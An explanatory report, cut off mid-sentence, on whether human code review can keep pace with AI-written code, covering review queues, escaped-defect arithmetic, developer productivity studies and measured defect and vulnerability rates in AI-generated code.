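# Can human code review keep pace with AI-generated code?

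## What code review does and what keeping pace means

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the shared code. Michael Fagan made this a formal procedure at IBM in 1976, with planning, individual preparation and a meeting at which the author and reviewers went through the code together. Most organizations now use a lighter process in which a tool displays the change, a colleague reviews it when time allows, and the author and reviewer exchange written comments.

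This worked partly because writing and reading code both took human time, so neither could get far ahead of the other. AI coding tools have upset that balance. A coding agent, an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps, can write and submit a whole change without a person typing any of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per reviewer doubled at one software company during such a shift. Whether reviewers can keep up depends a good deal on what review is meant to achieve.

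### From submission to merge

Suppose a developer has to fix a billing program that charges some customers twice. She starts a branch, a separate line of the codebase where she can work without disturbing anyone, and records her edits as commits, which are small, reversible steps, each with a short description. When the fix seems to work, she opens a pull request ("change" for short), which is a proposed set of code changes submitted for checking before it joins the main codebase. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) treat this sequence as a production line from lines of code to finished releases. In their data, the gains from AI shrink at each later stage, which they attribute to the human work that remains there, including review.

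Code review starts with automated checks. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the process at Google, using interviews, a survey and the logs of about 9 million changes. A developer there looks over her own change alongside the output of automatic analyzers. Style checks and the relevant tests also run, and if one fails, she must explicitly override it to commit the change.

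She then sends the change to a reviewer, who sees a diff, a display of the lines she removed and added, and comments on particular lines. She answers each comment or edits the code and uploads a new version. They repeat this until the reviewer approves. One approval is usually enough at Google, though an owner of that part of the codebase must have agreed. She can then merge the change into the main codebase, and it reaches users in a later release.

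At Google all this was quick. The median change touched 24 lines, over 80% of changes needed at most one round of comments, and the median review took under 4 hours from start to finish. The median reviewer handled 4 changes a week, and developers spent 3.2 hours a week on reviewing on average. Those logs end in 2016, so they make a fair picture of review before coding agents, at a company that was unusually good at it. (Earlier research had put the median time to approval at three Microsoft projects between about 15 and 20 hours.)

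A coding agent can now do nearly everything on the author's side of a code review, including replying to comments. A company can run more automated checks by paying for more machines, but this does not give reviewers more hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that review capacity does not grow just because agents can produce more patches.

### What the reading is for

Bird and Bacchelli studied code review by teams at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. Finding defects was the main motivation people gave, but the reviews had less to do with defects than expected. Sadowski and colleagues got a similar result from a small survey that asked 44 Google engineers about a change each had recently put through review. Two said that the comments had found a bug. All 44 agreed that code review at Google was valuable, so presumably they were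 getting something else out of it.

Part of code review is judging whether a change solves the right problem and fits the rest of the system. A change can pass every test and still be a bad idea. This part of review seems to be growing. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question, 71% said their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI tools had cleared away the small faults. But prototypes now also take so little effort to build that developers discuss the design less beforehand, and the reviewer may first see it in finished code.

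Review also spreads knowledge, and at Google this purpose came first. One of the company's earliest employees told Sadowski and colleagues that Google introduced review mainly to force developers to write code that other developers could understand, and that catching bugs was welcome but secondary. Review would also ensure that more than one person knew each piece of the codebase, so that the knowledge stayed when somebody left.

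Finally, an approval assigns responsibility by recording that a particular person, other than the author, accepted the change. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, require human review of every change partly for this reason. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) leaves responsibility out of its four goals for review, which are finding defects, enforcing style, transferring knowledge and keeping the team aware of what is changing. Monperrus argues that coding agents can now serve all four better and more cheaply than people, but he would keep human approval for high-risk changes, for novel architecture, and for regulated code where a named human must bear legal accountability.

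### Three senses of keeping pace

With several purposes in play, "keeping pace" can mean at least three things:

- Changes do not queue indefinitely.
- The number of escaped defects, meaning defects that pass review and get merged, does not rise.
- Someone still understands the code.

A team can manage one of these while failing at another. The queue is the easiest to measure but also the easiest to fake, since a team that approves everything unread has no queue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* raises a similar problem with practitioners' reports of large volumes of generated code, all of it subject to human approval. The volume doesn't show how closely anyone read the code, how many defects escaped, or whether the human approval step ever changed a decision.

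### When the queue grows

Utilization is the share of the available reviewing time that incoming changes use up:

utilization = (changes per week × hours per change) ÷ reviewer hours available per week

A hypothetical team of ten reviewers has 60 hours a week for review, 6 hours each. Six hours is plausible, since the median respondent to Newman and colleagues reported 6 to 10. If the team receives 100 changes a week and spends 30 minutes on each, it uses 50 of its 60 hours, a utilization of 83%.

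It looks as if the team has room to spare, but waiting times climb well before capacity runs out. The simplest model, in the University of Bristol's *Simple queueing models* (2012), has a single reviewer who takes changes in order of arrival and never pauses while one is waiting. Changes arrive at random, and some take longer to review than others. The mean time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is then:

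mean time to completion = service time ÷ (1 − utilization)

The service time here is the average length of a review, 30 minutes. The mean time to completion is 1 hour at 50% utilization, 2.5 hours at 80%, 10 hours at 95%, and 50 hours at 99%. It rises this steeply because reviewers can't save up spare time. A reviewer who has nothing to read on Monday can't use that hour for Thursday's rush, so each burst of changes has to be cleared in the spare time that follows it. Going from 80% to 95% utilization cuts that spare time from a fifth of the reviewer's hours to a twentieth, and the mean time to completion quadruples. At exactly 100%, random bunching makes the backlog grow without limit, though more slowly than it would if changes arrived faster than reviewers could handle them.

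These are hours of reviewing time, so someone who reviews 6 hours a week needs more than a week and a half to complete 10 of them.

A team that shares one queue does much better than a single reviewer. If any of the ten reviewers could take any change, the several-server version of the model would give about 39 minutes at 83% utilization and about 80 minutes at 95%. The curve still rises sharply near full load, but the rise starts at a higher utilization. How much a real team benefits depends on how many people can competently review a given file. If only one person knows the billing code, changes to it go through a single-reviewer queue, even if the other nine reviewers are idle.

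Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, simulated the same mechanism in a whole delivery pipeline, with eight developers who start a new change as soon as they finish the last. When AI raised the number of changes, the time from commit to production fell by 13% where reviewers had spare capacity, but rose elsewhere, sharply so once review was saturated. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence that review is saturated at any particular company. However, of the developers who responded to Newman and colleagues, 56% said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted authoring arrived, while 22% said it had become easier.

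Suppose the invented team now receives 300 changes a week. At 30 minutes each, reviews would take 150 hours, a utilization of 250%, and the backlog would grow by 180 changes every week. The team could find more reviewing hours or turn changes away, but the quickest remedy is to read faster. Its 60 hours allow 12 minutes per change, with no time to spare. To return to 83% utilization, the team would have to cut each review to 10 minutes.

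The queue is a flawed test because the formula treats hours per change as fixed, yet that is the one quantity a reviewer under pressure can alter without asking anybody. Monperrus argues, as part of his case against mandatory human review, that the longer the queue grows, the more review degrades into a formality under time pressure.

### When defects escape

The cost of reading faster shows up in a second formula:

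escaped defects = changes × defects per change × (1 − detection rate)

Defect density is the number of defects per change, counted here after the automated checks have run. The detection rate is the share of those defects that the reviewer finds. The invented team has a defect density of 0.2, or one defect in every five changes, and a detection rate of 50%. Both numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and real detection rates vary widely with the reviewer and the kind of defect.

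| Invented team | Changes per week | Changes read | Detection rate on changes read | Escaped defects per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | all, 30 minutes each | 50% | 10 |
| Faster reading, same detection | 300 | all, 12 minutes each | 50% | 30 |
| Faster reading, worse detection | 300 | all, 12 minutes each | 30% | 42 |
| A third read as before, the rest merged unread | 300 | 100, 30 minutes each | 50% | 50 |

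The number of escaped defects triples to 30 even on the optimistic assumption that a reviewer finds as many in 12 minutes as in 30. In the last row, reviewers miss 10 defects, and another 40 are in the 200 changes that nobody opened.

On these numbers, skimming everything catches more defects than reading a third of it properly, unless skimming pushes detection below about 17%. This assumes the team picks its third at random. If reviewers could tell in advance which changes were risky, and the third they read held two thirds of the defects, 40 defects would escape, slightly fewer than with skimming at 30% detection. The case for selective reading therefore depends on how well reviewers can predict where the defects are.

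To keep the number of missed defects at 10 with 300 changes, reviewers would have to find 83% of the defects, in less than half the time per change. Alternatively, the detection rate could stay the same if the code arrived with a third as many defects per change. Reviewers control only the detection rate. If coding agents wrote much cleaner code than people do, human review could keep pace in this sense without improving, but if they write worse code, the tripling above understates the problem.

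In the second row, the number of escaped defects *per change* is still 0.1, and the team has shipped three times as many changes. Someone who cares about the quality of the average change could object to counting this way and fairly say that nothing has got worse. For ordinary bugs this seems reasonable, at least if the extra changes are worth having. It is harder to defend for vulnerabilities, the defects that an attacker can exploit, because an attacker may need only one and now has three times as many to find.

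### When nobody understands the code

The third sense has no formula, and the available measures are rough. Sadowski and colleagues counted the distinct files that Google developers had edited and the distinct files they had either edited or reviewed. The second number was clearly larger, so review had at least exposed developers to code they had not written. These counts don't measure whether the developers understood that code or remembered it a month later.

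When a person writes a change by hand, that person should understand it, and review helps a second person understand it. When an agent writes the change and the person who submits it has not looked closely, the reviewer may be the first human to follow the reasoning, and may not manage to in 12 minutes. Newman and colleagues found signs of this. Among their respondents, 49% said authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before AI-assisted authoring, and 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee was reluctant to hand code review over to an agent because it was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product".

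The same survey gives no clear sign that understanding has declined overall. 43% of respondents agreed that review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase and 38% disagreed, a difference too small to be statistically significant. A larger share, 62%, agreed that review now feels less like a chance to mentor, while 19% disagreed. Self-reports may be a poor guide to understanding, since people often discover that nobody understands a piece of code only when it breaks.

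## How much more code reaches reviewers

The hypothetical team of ten ran out of reviewing time when its weekly changes tripled. Whether real teams face a similar shortage depends on how many more changes developers submit once they use AI. Technology companies usually publish the share of their new code that AI wrote instead, but that share can rise steeply while the amount of new code stays the same.

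### Shares of AI-written code

At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, and engineers still reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. By October 2026, the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called the 75% figure "like meaningless" because AI now influences every piece of code its engineers touch, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

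Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a similar number. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

Both companies sell AI coding tools, and each counts by its own rules, which greatly affect the result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average nearer 50% of merged lines. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that AI wrote 100% of his own code, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. The share is much lower outside the AI laboratories. In DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, developers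 at more than 500 organizations estimated that AI had written an average of about 30% of their merged code in the first quarter of 2026.

None of these shares gives a volume, because the total also depends on how much code people still write:

total code = code written by people ÷ (1 − AI share)

The AI share of Google's code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in April 2026, but these published shares are not enough to work out whether the total amount of code grew. The total would have tripled if engineers still typed as much code themselves, but it would not have changed if AI only replaced their typing.

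The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's figure that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff estimated only about four times as much output. The eightfold increase is a little odd alongside the 80% share, because the remaining fifth would be 1.6 times the 2024 volume, so engineers could be writing more code without Claude than they did in 2024. Presumably the true share is well above 80%, or the typical engineer is unlike the average one. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes that Anthropic concedes lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. Reviewers have less reason to discount the line count, since somebody has to read a long-winded change whether or not it achieves much.

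Google's most useful figure for measuring how much more code reaches reviewers is the number of changes its engineers submit. In Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*, Pichai says that this number rose 30% in the four weeks after the company launched Argon, a coding agent for its own staff, and that reverts fell by a third. A 30% increase would raise the invented team's workload from 50 hours to 65, which is more than the 60 it has. Four weeks is a short time, though, and developers often submit more while they are trying out a new tool. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell what caused the rise or how much of it will last.

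### Comparing developers before and after

Demirer and colleagues have such a comparison group. In a working paper of May 2026 for the National Bureau of Economic Research, they followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting and sharing code, and combined public activity there with Microsoft's internal records of who used its Copilot tools. They studied three generations of tools:

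- Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types.
- Synchronous agents write and edit code while the developer watches and steers.
- Asynchronous agents take an assigned task, work on it alone and come back with a pull request.

Suppose a developer averaged 4 commits a week before she started using an agent and 10 a week some months later. Her output rose by 150%, but some of that might have happened anyway, because the project got busier or because of the time of year. So the researchers pair her with a developer who never adopted the agent, had a similar record over the preceding 12 weeks, and opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They follow him through the same weeks of that earlier year. If his commits rose from 4 to 5 a week, or 25%, the difference-in-differences estimate of the agent's effect is 150% minus 25%, or 125% of her original output.

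The year's gap is needed because by 2025 a developer with no visible AI use might well have been using AI in private, which would make the comparison understate the effect. The matching pull request is meant to account for people's tendency to pick up new tools when they are already busy. To test how well this worked, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. After 21 to 30 weeks, subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, were making 14% more commits than their matches, which the researchers treat as no lasting effect. People who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, were making 23% more, and those who adopted synchronous agents were making 109% more. Even if the whole Docker effect were bias, most of the agents' effect would remain.

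The table gives the effects at 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting has died down.

| Weekly measure | Autocomplete alone | Synchronous agents alone | Asynchronous agents alone | Cumulative, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
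| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | about +30% |

The cumulative column is the sum of the other three (for commits, 36 + 109 + 34 = 179). No group of developers was observed going from no AI to all three tools, and the autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted it in 2022, who were much more active than those who adopted agents in 2025. The well-known comparison of 180% more commits with 30% more releases includes asynchronous agents only in the commit figure because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, they cannot release software directly. Excluding them from both figures still leaves a very large gap, about 145% against 30%.

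A 65% rise in pull requests would bring the hypothetical team's reviewers 165 changes a week, which would take 82.5 hours to read at the old pace. The cumulative figure would bring them about 250 changes a week.

A team should probably expect a smaller increase than that, at least with the tools of 2025. Demirer and colleagues average each developer's percentage change, so a developer who commits once a fortnight counts as much as one who commits every few hours. The percentage increase is much larger for developers who commit rarely. Among the least active quarter, who averaged 0.4 commits a week, synchronous agents raised commits by 217%, which is less than one extra commit a week. Among the most active quarter, who averaged 20.7, the rise was 62%, or about 13 extra commits. Weighting the four quarters by their number of commits lowers the overall increase from 109% to about 70%. This is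 a rough estimate from the published averages, and the same correction for pull requests might be larger or smaller.

The estimate could also be too high or too low for other reasons. Developers chose to adopt these tools, and some may have done so because they had a big project ahead, which matching on past activity cannot account for. The estimate also includes the effect of anything else that changed for developers from one year to the next. The data cover only public repositories, whereas most company code is private. But the tools have since improved. Among developers who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits levelled off in mid-2025 and rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, that November. From an analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimates that the share of GitHub projects where agents are at work has more than doubled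 since late 2025.

It is harder to say whether each change has also become longer. A 741% rise in lines and a 65% rise in pull requests would imply that the average pull request is about five times as long, but this estimate is unreliable because line counts are heavily skewed and many commits reach a codebase without a pull request. Before adopting an agent, developers in the pooled sample changed an average of about 26,000 lines a week, far more than anyone types, while the median Claude Code adopter changed about 1,600. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* describes smaller and more frequent commits as the new norm, which would help reviewers. However, Demirer and colleagues found that the average number of lines per commit did not fall among AI adopters.

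### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects with a model of production in layers, running from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. At each layer, somebody has to combine what arrives from the layer below with further effort, such as checking it, fitting it together or deciding what to do with it. With autocomplete, all of that further effort is human. The model writes the output of a layer as:

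output = [w × (input from below)^ρ + (1 − w) × (effort at this layer)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here w is the weight on the input from below, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. When it is high, plentiful code can stand in for scarce human time. When it is zero, production needs the two in fixed proportions, just as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, and extra wheels are useless. The paper's estimate of σ is 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions and makes ρ equal to −3.

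An illustration with equal weights, which are not the paper's, shows what this implies. Set both inputs to 1, so that output is also 1, and then double the input from AI while human effort stays the same:

(½ × 2⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

Doubling the supply raises output by about 21%. With an unlimited supply from AI, the first term falls to zero and output rises by at most 26% (0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26), so the first doubling provides most of the possible gain.

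Demirer and colleagues estimate a weight of 0.75 for the input from below, which allows larger gains. Doubling that input then raises a layer's output by 43%, and no increase in the input can raise it by more than 59%. But a line of code has five more layers to pass through before release, and each one reduces the gain. With these parameters, an infinite supply of code would raise releases by about 9% after all five layers. The increase in code from autocomplete, a little more than a tripling, would also raise them by about 9%, compared with a measured effect of 10%.

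That close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose two parameters, the weight and the elasticity, to fit the five autocomplete results. They also assumed that both were the same at every layer. They call the production function "highly stylized" and don't claim to have identified the real one. When they applied the fitted function to synchronous agents, it underpredicted the effects on files, commits and pull requests by roughly two thirds. They attribute this to agents also helping at those higher layers, for instance by summarizing changes, whereas autocomplete only helps with typing. This is plausible, and it means the ceiling holds only where human effort remains a necessary and fixed input, so an agent that took over some of that effort would raise the ceiling.

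### How much of the gap is review

Demirer and colleagues name review among the human bottlenecks, but they infer the bottlenecks from the pattern of shrinking effects. They did not measure how long reviewers took or how many changes were waiting, so the gap between code and releases is not a measure of how much review delays releases.

The paper's table suggests that much of the shrinkage happens before review. It counts pull requests when their authors open them, before any reviewer has seen them. With autocomplete, the gain fell from 228% in lines of code to 11% in pull requests and 10% in releases, so review had almost nothing left to hold back. With synchronous agents, the gain fell from 741% to 65% before review and to 20% afterwards. Review by a second person can directly account only for the drop from 65% to 20%.

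Review might still matter indirectly. Authors check an agent's code before they submit it, which counts as human review in the model, and an author who knows her colleagues are overloaded may hold a change back. Some of the early drop is probably padding, though, because agents write more lines than a person would for the same job.

The drop from 65% to 20% has several possible causes besides slow reviewers. A release bundles many changes, so a project that releases monthly can put twice as much into each release without releasing more often. Developers also have to test and polish their work, as Demirer and colleagues point out, and find something that people want. The estimate for releases is also limited. It covers only developers who had made a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which is 2,800 of the roughly 17,000 who adopted Claude Code. Releases rose by 29% in that group. For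 GitHub's synchronous agent and OpenAI's Codex, the estimates were 1% and 0.2%, neither distinguishable from zero.

Demand seems to limit how many new apps find users. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings grew from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them, but faster code review would not have given them an audience in either case.

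Merged pull requests are a more direct measure of what reaches reviewers than releases are. The monthly number merged on public GitHub projects grew roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024 and has risen well above that trend since early 2025. Many of the extra changes are therefore being merged, though the count doesn't show whether anyone read them. Approving changes without reading them raises the count and shortens the review queue, so a small gap between changes submitted and changes merged would be weak evidence that review was keeping up.

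If AI-written changes have more defects, careful reviewers will send more of them back, which will widen the gap even if reviewers have enough time. Demirer and colleagues had only indirect signs of quality, such as ratings and downloads, and could not separate the effect of defects from that of a shortage of reviewing time.

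## Defects and vulnerabilities in AI-written code

Researchers have used three main methods to measure how faulty AI-written code is. They give models test tasks and check the answers, they scan AI-written code in public repositories, and they track code after it is merged to see how long its faults last and how hard it is to change.

Giving every model the same test tasks makes models easy to compare, but the failure rate depends on which tasks the tester picks. Repository scans cover code that developers chose to keep, but someone first has to work out which of it AI wrote. Outcomes after the merge are closest to what a software team cares about, but they take months to appear, and by then the tools have usually changed.

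Most of this research relies on scanners, programs that search code for known bad patterns without running it. A scanner can check hundreds of thousands of commits, but each issue it reports may be a real defect, a matter of taste or a false alarm.

### Models given test tasks

The most quoted figure comes from Veracode (2025), a company that sells application security. It gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 models and found a vulnerability in 45% of the results. A model could complete each task securely or insecurely (Security Today, *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks*, 2025). For example, if the task is to look up a customer by name, a secure program sends the name to the database separately from the command, while an insecure one pastes the name into the command itself. Both programs work for ordinary names, but the insecure one lets an attacker run his own commands by typing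 a carefully worded "name", an attack called SQL injection.

The 45% is therefore the rate at which models introduced a vulnerability on tasks that invited one, and a lot of everyday coding involves no such task. It is a poor estimate of the share of AI-written code that is vulnerable, and without scores for human developers on the same tasks, it can't be used to show that AI is worse than people.

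A test's failure rate also depends heavily on which vulnerabilities it tests for. In the 2025 test, models avoided SQL injection 80% of the time, according to ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*. They avoided log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records, only 12% of the time. The overall failure rate would have been 20% if the test had covered only SQL injection and 88% if it had covered only log injection.

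Newer models have barely improved. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56%, up from 55%. For cross-site scripting, where a web page runs code that an attacker has planted, the rate rose from 13.5% in 2025 to 15% in Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026).

The 11 models that Veracode added in 2026 did not do much better than the flat overall average. A few much better newcomers would hardly move that average, because it covers four rounds of testing and more than 100 models, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). Among the 11, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 68%, six others scored between 50% and 53%, and the worst failed about half the tasks. Whatever the remaining four scored, the average for the 11 must be between about 52% and 60%. Specializing in code did not help either, since Veracode found that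 coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%.

A small test from outside the security industry also found that newer models were not reliably safer. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 26 Python prompts designed to test for particular weaknesses, and ran the set 20 times with each model. Two scanners found nothing wrong with 54% of the first drafts from Opus 4.8, 47% from Sonnet 4.6, 35% from Sonnet 5 and 31% from Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5 did worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. The test used only 26 prompts, so the ranking might not hold on other tasks.

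Counts of weaknesses in first drafts overstate how many would reach a reviewer on a team that runs scanners. When Surikov showed the models the scanners' findings and an AI checker's comments and asked for a corrected version, the number of findings fell by 57% on average. This probably overstates the improvement, because the same scanners also checked the corrected versions. At least one new kind of weakness appeared in 18% of those versions.

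### People and models writing the same functions

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compares human and AI versions of the same functions, which are short, self-contained pieces of code. The researchers started with about 507,000 Python and Java functions that people had written for public GitHub projects, each with a sentence or two describing what it did. An existing dataset supplied the versions ChatGPT had written from those descriptions, and the researchers generated two more sets with DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. They then ran the same scanners on all four versions.

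The table gives their results. The last column is a rough calculation from their totals and average lengths.

| Language and author | Functions with a defect | Functions with a vulnerability | Average lines | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, human | 55% | 5.6% | 12.7 | 7 |
| Python, ChatGPT | 39% | 8.0% | 6.9 | 20 |
| Python, DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 8.0% | 5.2 | 27 |
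| Python, Qwen-Coder | 62% | 5.7% | 4.5 | 27 |
| Java, human | 34% | 3.0% | 13.4 | 4 |
| Java, ChatGPT | 35% | 8.2% | 8.4 | 16 |
| Java, DeepSeek-Coder | 70% | 19.6% | 6.7 | 52 |
| Java, Qwen-Coder | 27% | 6.1% | 6.1 | 16 |

Neither human nor AI-written code was consistently better on ordinary defects. The human code did best on vulnerabilities in both languages, though its lead over Qwen-Coder in Python was tiny.

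That lead depends on whether vulnerabilities are counted per function or per line. Qwen-Coder's Python functions were about as likely as the human ones to contain a vulnerability, but they were a third as long, so they had nearly four times as many vulnerabilities per line. For ordinary defects, the choice of unit can reverse the result. Qwen-Coder's Java had fewer defects per function than the human code (0.56 against 0.91) but more per 1,000 lines (about 90 against 68).

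Counting per function seems fairer if both versions do the same job, but it's not clear that they do. Cotroneo and colleagues warn that the shorter AI versions may leave out error handling and unusual cases, and scanners don't always flag a missing check.

The kinds of vulnerability differed too. About half of those in the human-written Python were failures to check for exceptional conditions. The most common one in ChatGPT's code was OS command injection, which can let an attacker run commands on the machine. It appeared 13,419 times in ChatGPT's functions and 2,243 times in the human-written ones.

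The comparison is unfair to the models because the human functions came from popular projects, where other people had presumably already read, used and corrected many of them, while the AI functions were untested first drafts. The models are also old (the ChatGPT version dates from April 2023).

The scanner found 2.3 times as many ordinary defects in the human-written Python as in ChatGPT's. About 47% of the human defects came from a single rule, which forbids accessing parts of a program that their author has marked as internal. Developers often break this rule on purpose. Without it, the human code had 1.3 times as many defects as ChatGPT's.

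### AI-written code in public repositories

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, studied AI-written code from real projects. In February 2024 they searched GitHub for comments that credited a tool, such as "by ChatGPT" or "with GitHub Copilot", and found 7,703 files, more than 90% of which credited ChatGPT. Of the 7,117 files they could analyze, 861 (12.1%) contained at least one security weakness. The rate was between 16% and 19% for ChatGPT's and Copilot's Python and between 2% and 8% for their TypeScript.

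They treated everything below the comment as AI-written, but the median distance from the comment to the first weakness was 43 lines, and a person may well have written the code by that point. They also suspect that students and beginners are more likely to credit an AI tool in a comment. The paper's totals work out to one weakness per 163 lines of Python for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT, yet the paper ranks Copilot's Python as much cleaner per line.

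Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) identified AI-written code more reliably in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. Many coding tools add a signature to their commits, such as a "Co-authored-by" line in the description. The researchers used these signatures to find 302,579 commits by five AI tools in 6,299 fairly popular GitHub projects. They scanned each affected file before and after the commit, and counted an issue only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

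By this count, 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one issue. About 89% of the issues were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without breaking it. Only 0.5% of commits introduced an issue that the scanners classed as affecting correctness, and 1.7% introduced a security issue. Two of the researchers inspected 99 issues by hand and judged 86% to be real.

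In the same commits, AI tools removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748) but added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. Liu and colleagues did not compare these rates with those of human commits, because a commit without a signature may still contain AI-written code.

CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, compared AI-written and human-written code by counting the issues that its own tool raised in 470 open-source pull requests. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) reports an average of 10.83 issues in the AI-written changes and 6.45 in the human ones, or about 1.7 times as many. *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), reports that logic errors were 1.75 times as common in the AI-written changes and security findings 1.57 times as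 common.

CodeRabbit inferred authorship from co-author annotations, the same kind of signature that Liu and colleagues used, and classed changes without one as human. Any unsigned AI code in the human group would probably make the gap look smaller than it is. However, CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request, so if the AI-written ones were longer, their length would explain some of the gap. CodeRabbit also has a commercial interest in the result. Its tool found more than six issues in the average human change, so most of these issues are unlikely to be defects that would worry a team.

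### What happens after the merge

Liu and colleagues also found that 22.7% of the 464,900 issues they could track were still in the latest version of the project. One of the fixed issues was in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting data from websites. Devin, an AI agent, had written a function that used an undefined variable, so the function failed when anyone ran it. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

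Among these issues, 21% of those less than three months old remained, compared with 23% of those more than nine months old. If developers were fixing them steadily, a smaller share of the older ones should remain. The figures therefore suggest that developers fix some issues early and leave the rest alone, although the two groups come from different periods and probably from different versions of the tools. An issue also counts as gone if somebody deletes or rewrites the file, so the figures don't show how many issues developers fixed deliberately.

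Many surviving code smells may do no harm, but they matter if they make the next developer's work harder. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to extend. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting programs to new developers, who had to extend them without AI.

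The new developers took about as long with either kind of code, and the quality of their work did not differ significantly. The researchers measured quality partly with a score from CodeScene, the lead author's employer, that penalizes code smells. In the first phase, the AI users had finished in 31% less time at the median, so on this task the assistants saved time without noticeably hindering the next developer.

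This experiment is the best evidence against a maintainability penalty, because random assignment rules out most of the confounding from who uses AI and for what. It covers only one extension of one application, though, and could easily have missed a penalty of a few percent. It also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, when developers who used an assistant still steered the work closely.

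*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that did not. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the results, the projects that adopted Cursor sped up for a while, but their code became more complex and stayed that way. Complexity, which is roughly how tangled the code's logic is, was 9% higher than in projects that were otherwise developing in a similar way. Cursor had no significant effect of its own on the number of scanner warnings.

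The study also estimated what complexity costs later on. Doubling it cut the number of lines that developers subsequently added by 64.5%. If the relationship is proportional at smaller sizes too, a 9% increase would cut later output by about 12%. That is a noticeable drag but far from enough to cancel the gain, which by the study's own estimate would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity. (Adding fewer lines is also not the same as getting less done.)

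The two results are compatible. Borg and colleagues measured the effect of one feature on the next developer, while *Speed at the Cost of Quality* measured many months of accumulated changes. Harm too small to detect in a single feature could add up over hundreds. Michels and colleagues report that the code-analysis company GitClear found signs of such a build-up. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of changes that tidied up existing code fell from 25% to under 10%, and duplicated code roughly quadrupled. But those figures describe code in general, so they don't show that AI was responsible.

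### Why the rates disagree

The headline rates range from 45% of test tasks through 12% of files to 9% of commits, or 1.7% of commits if only security counts. Much of this spread would appear even if all the code were equally good, because a longer piece of code has more room for something to go wrong. If vulnerabilities are scattered at random, the share of pieces with at least one is:

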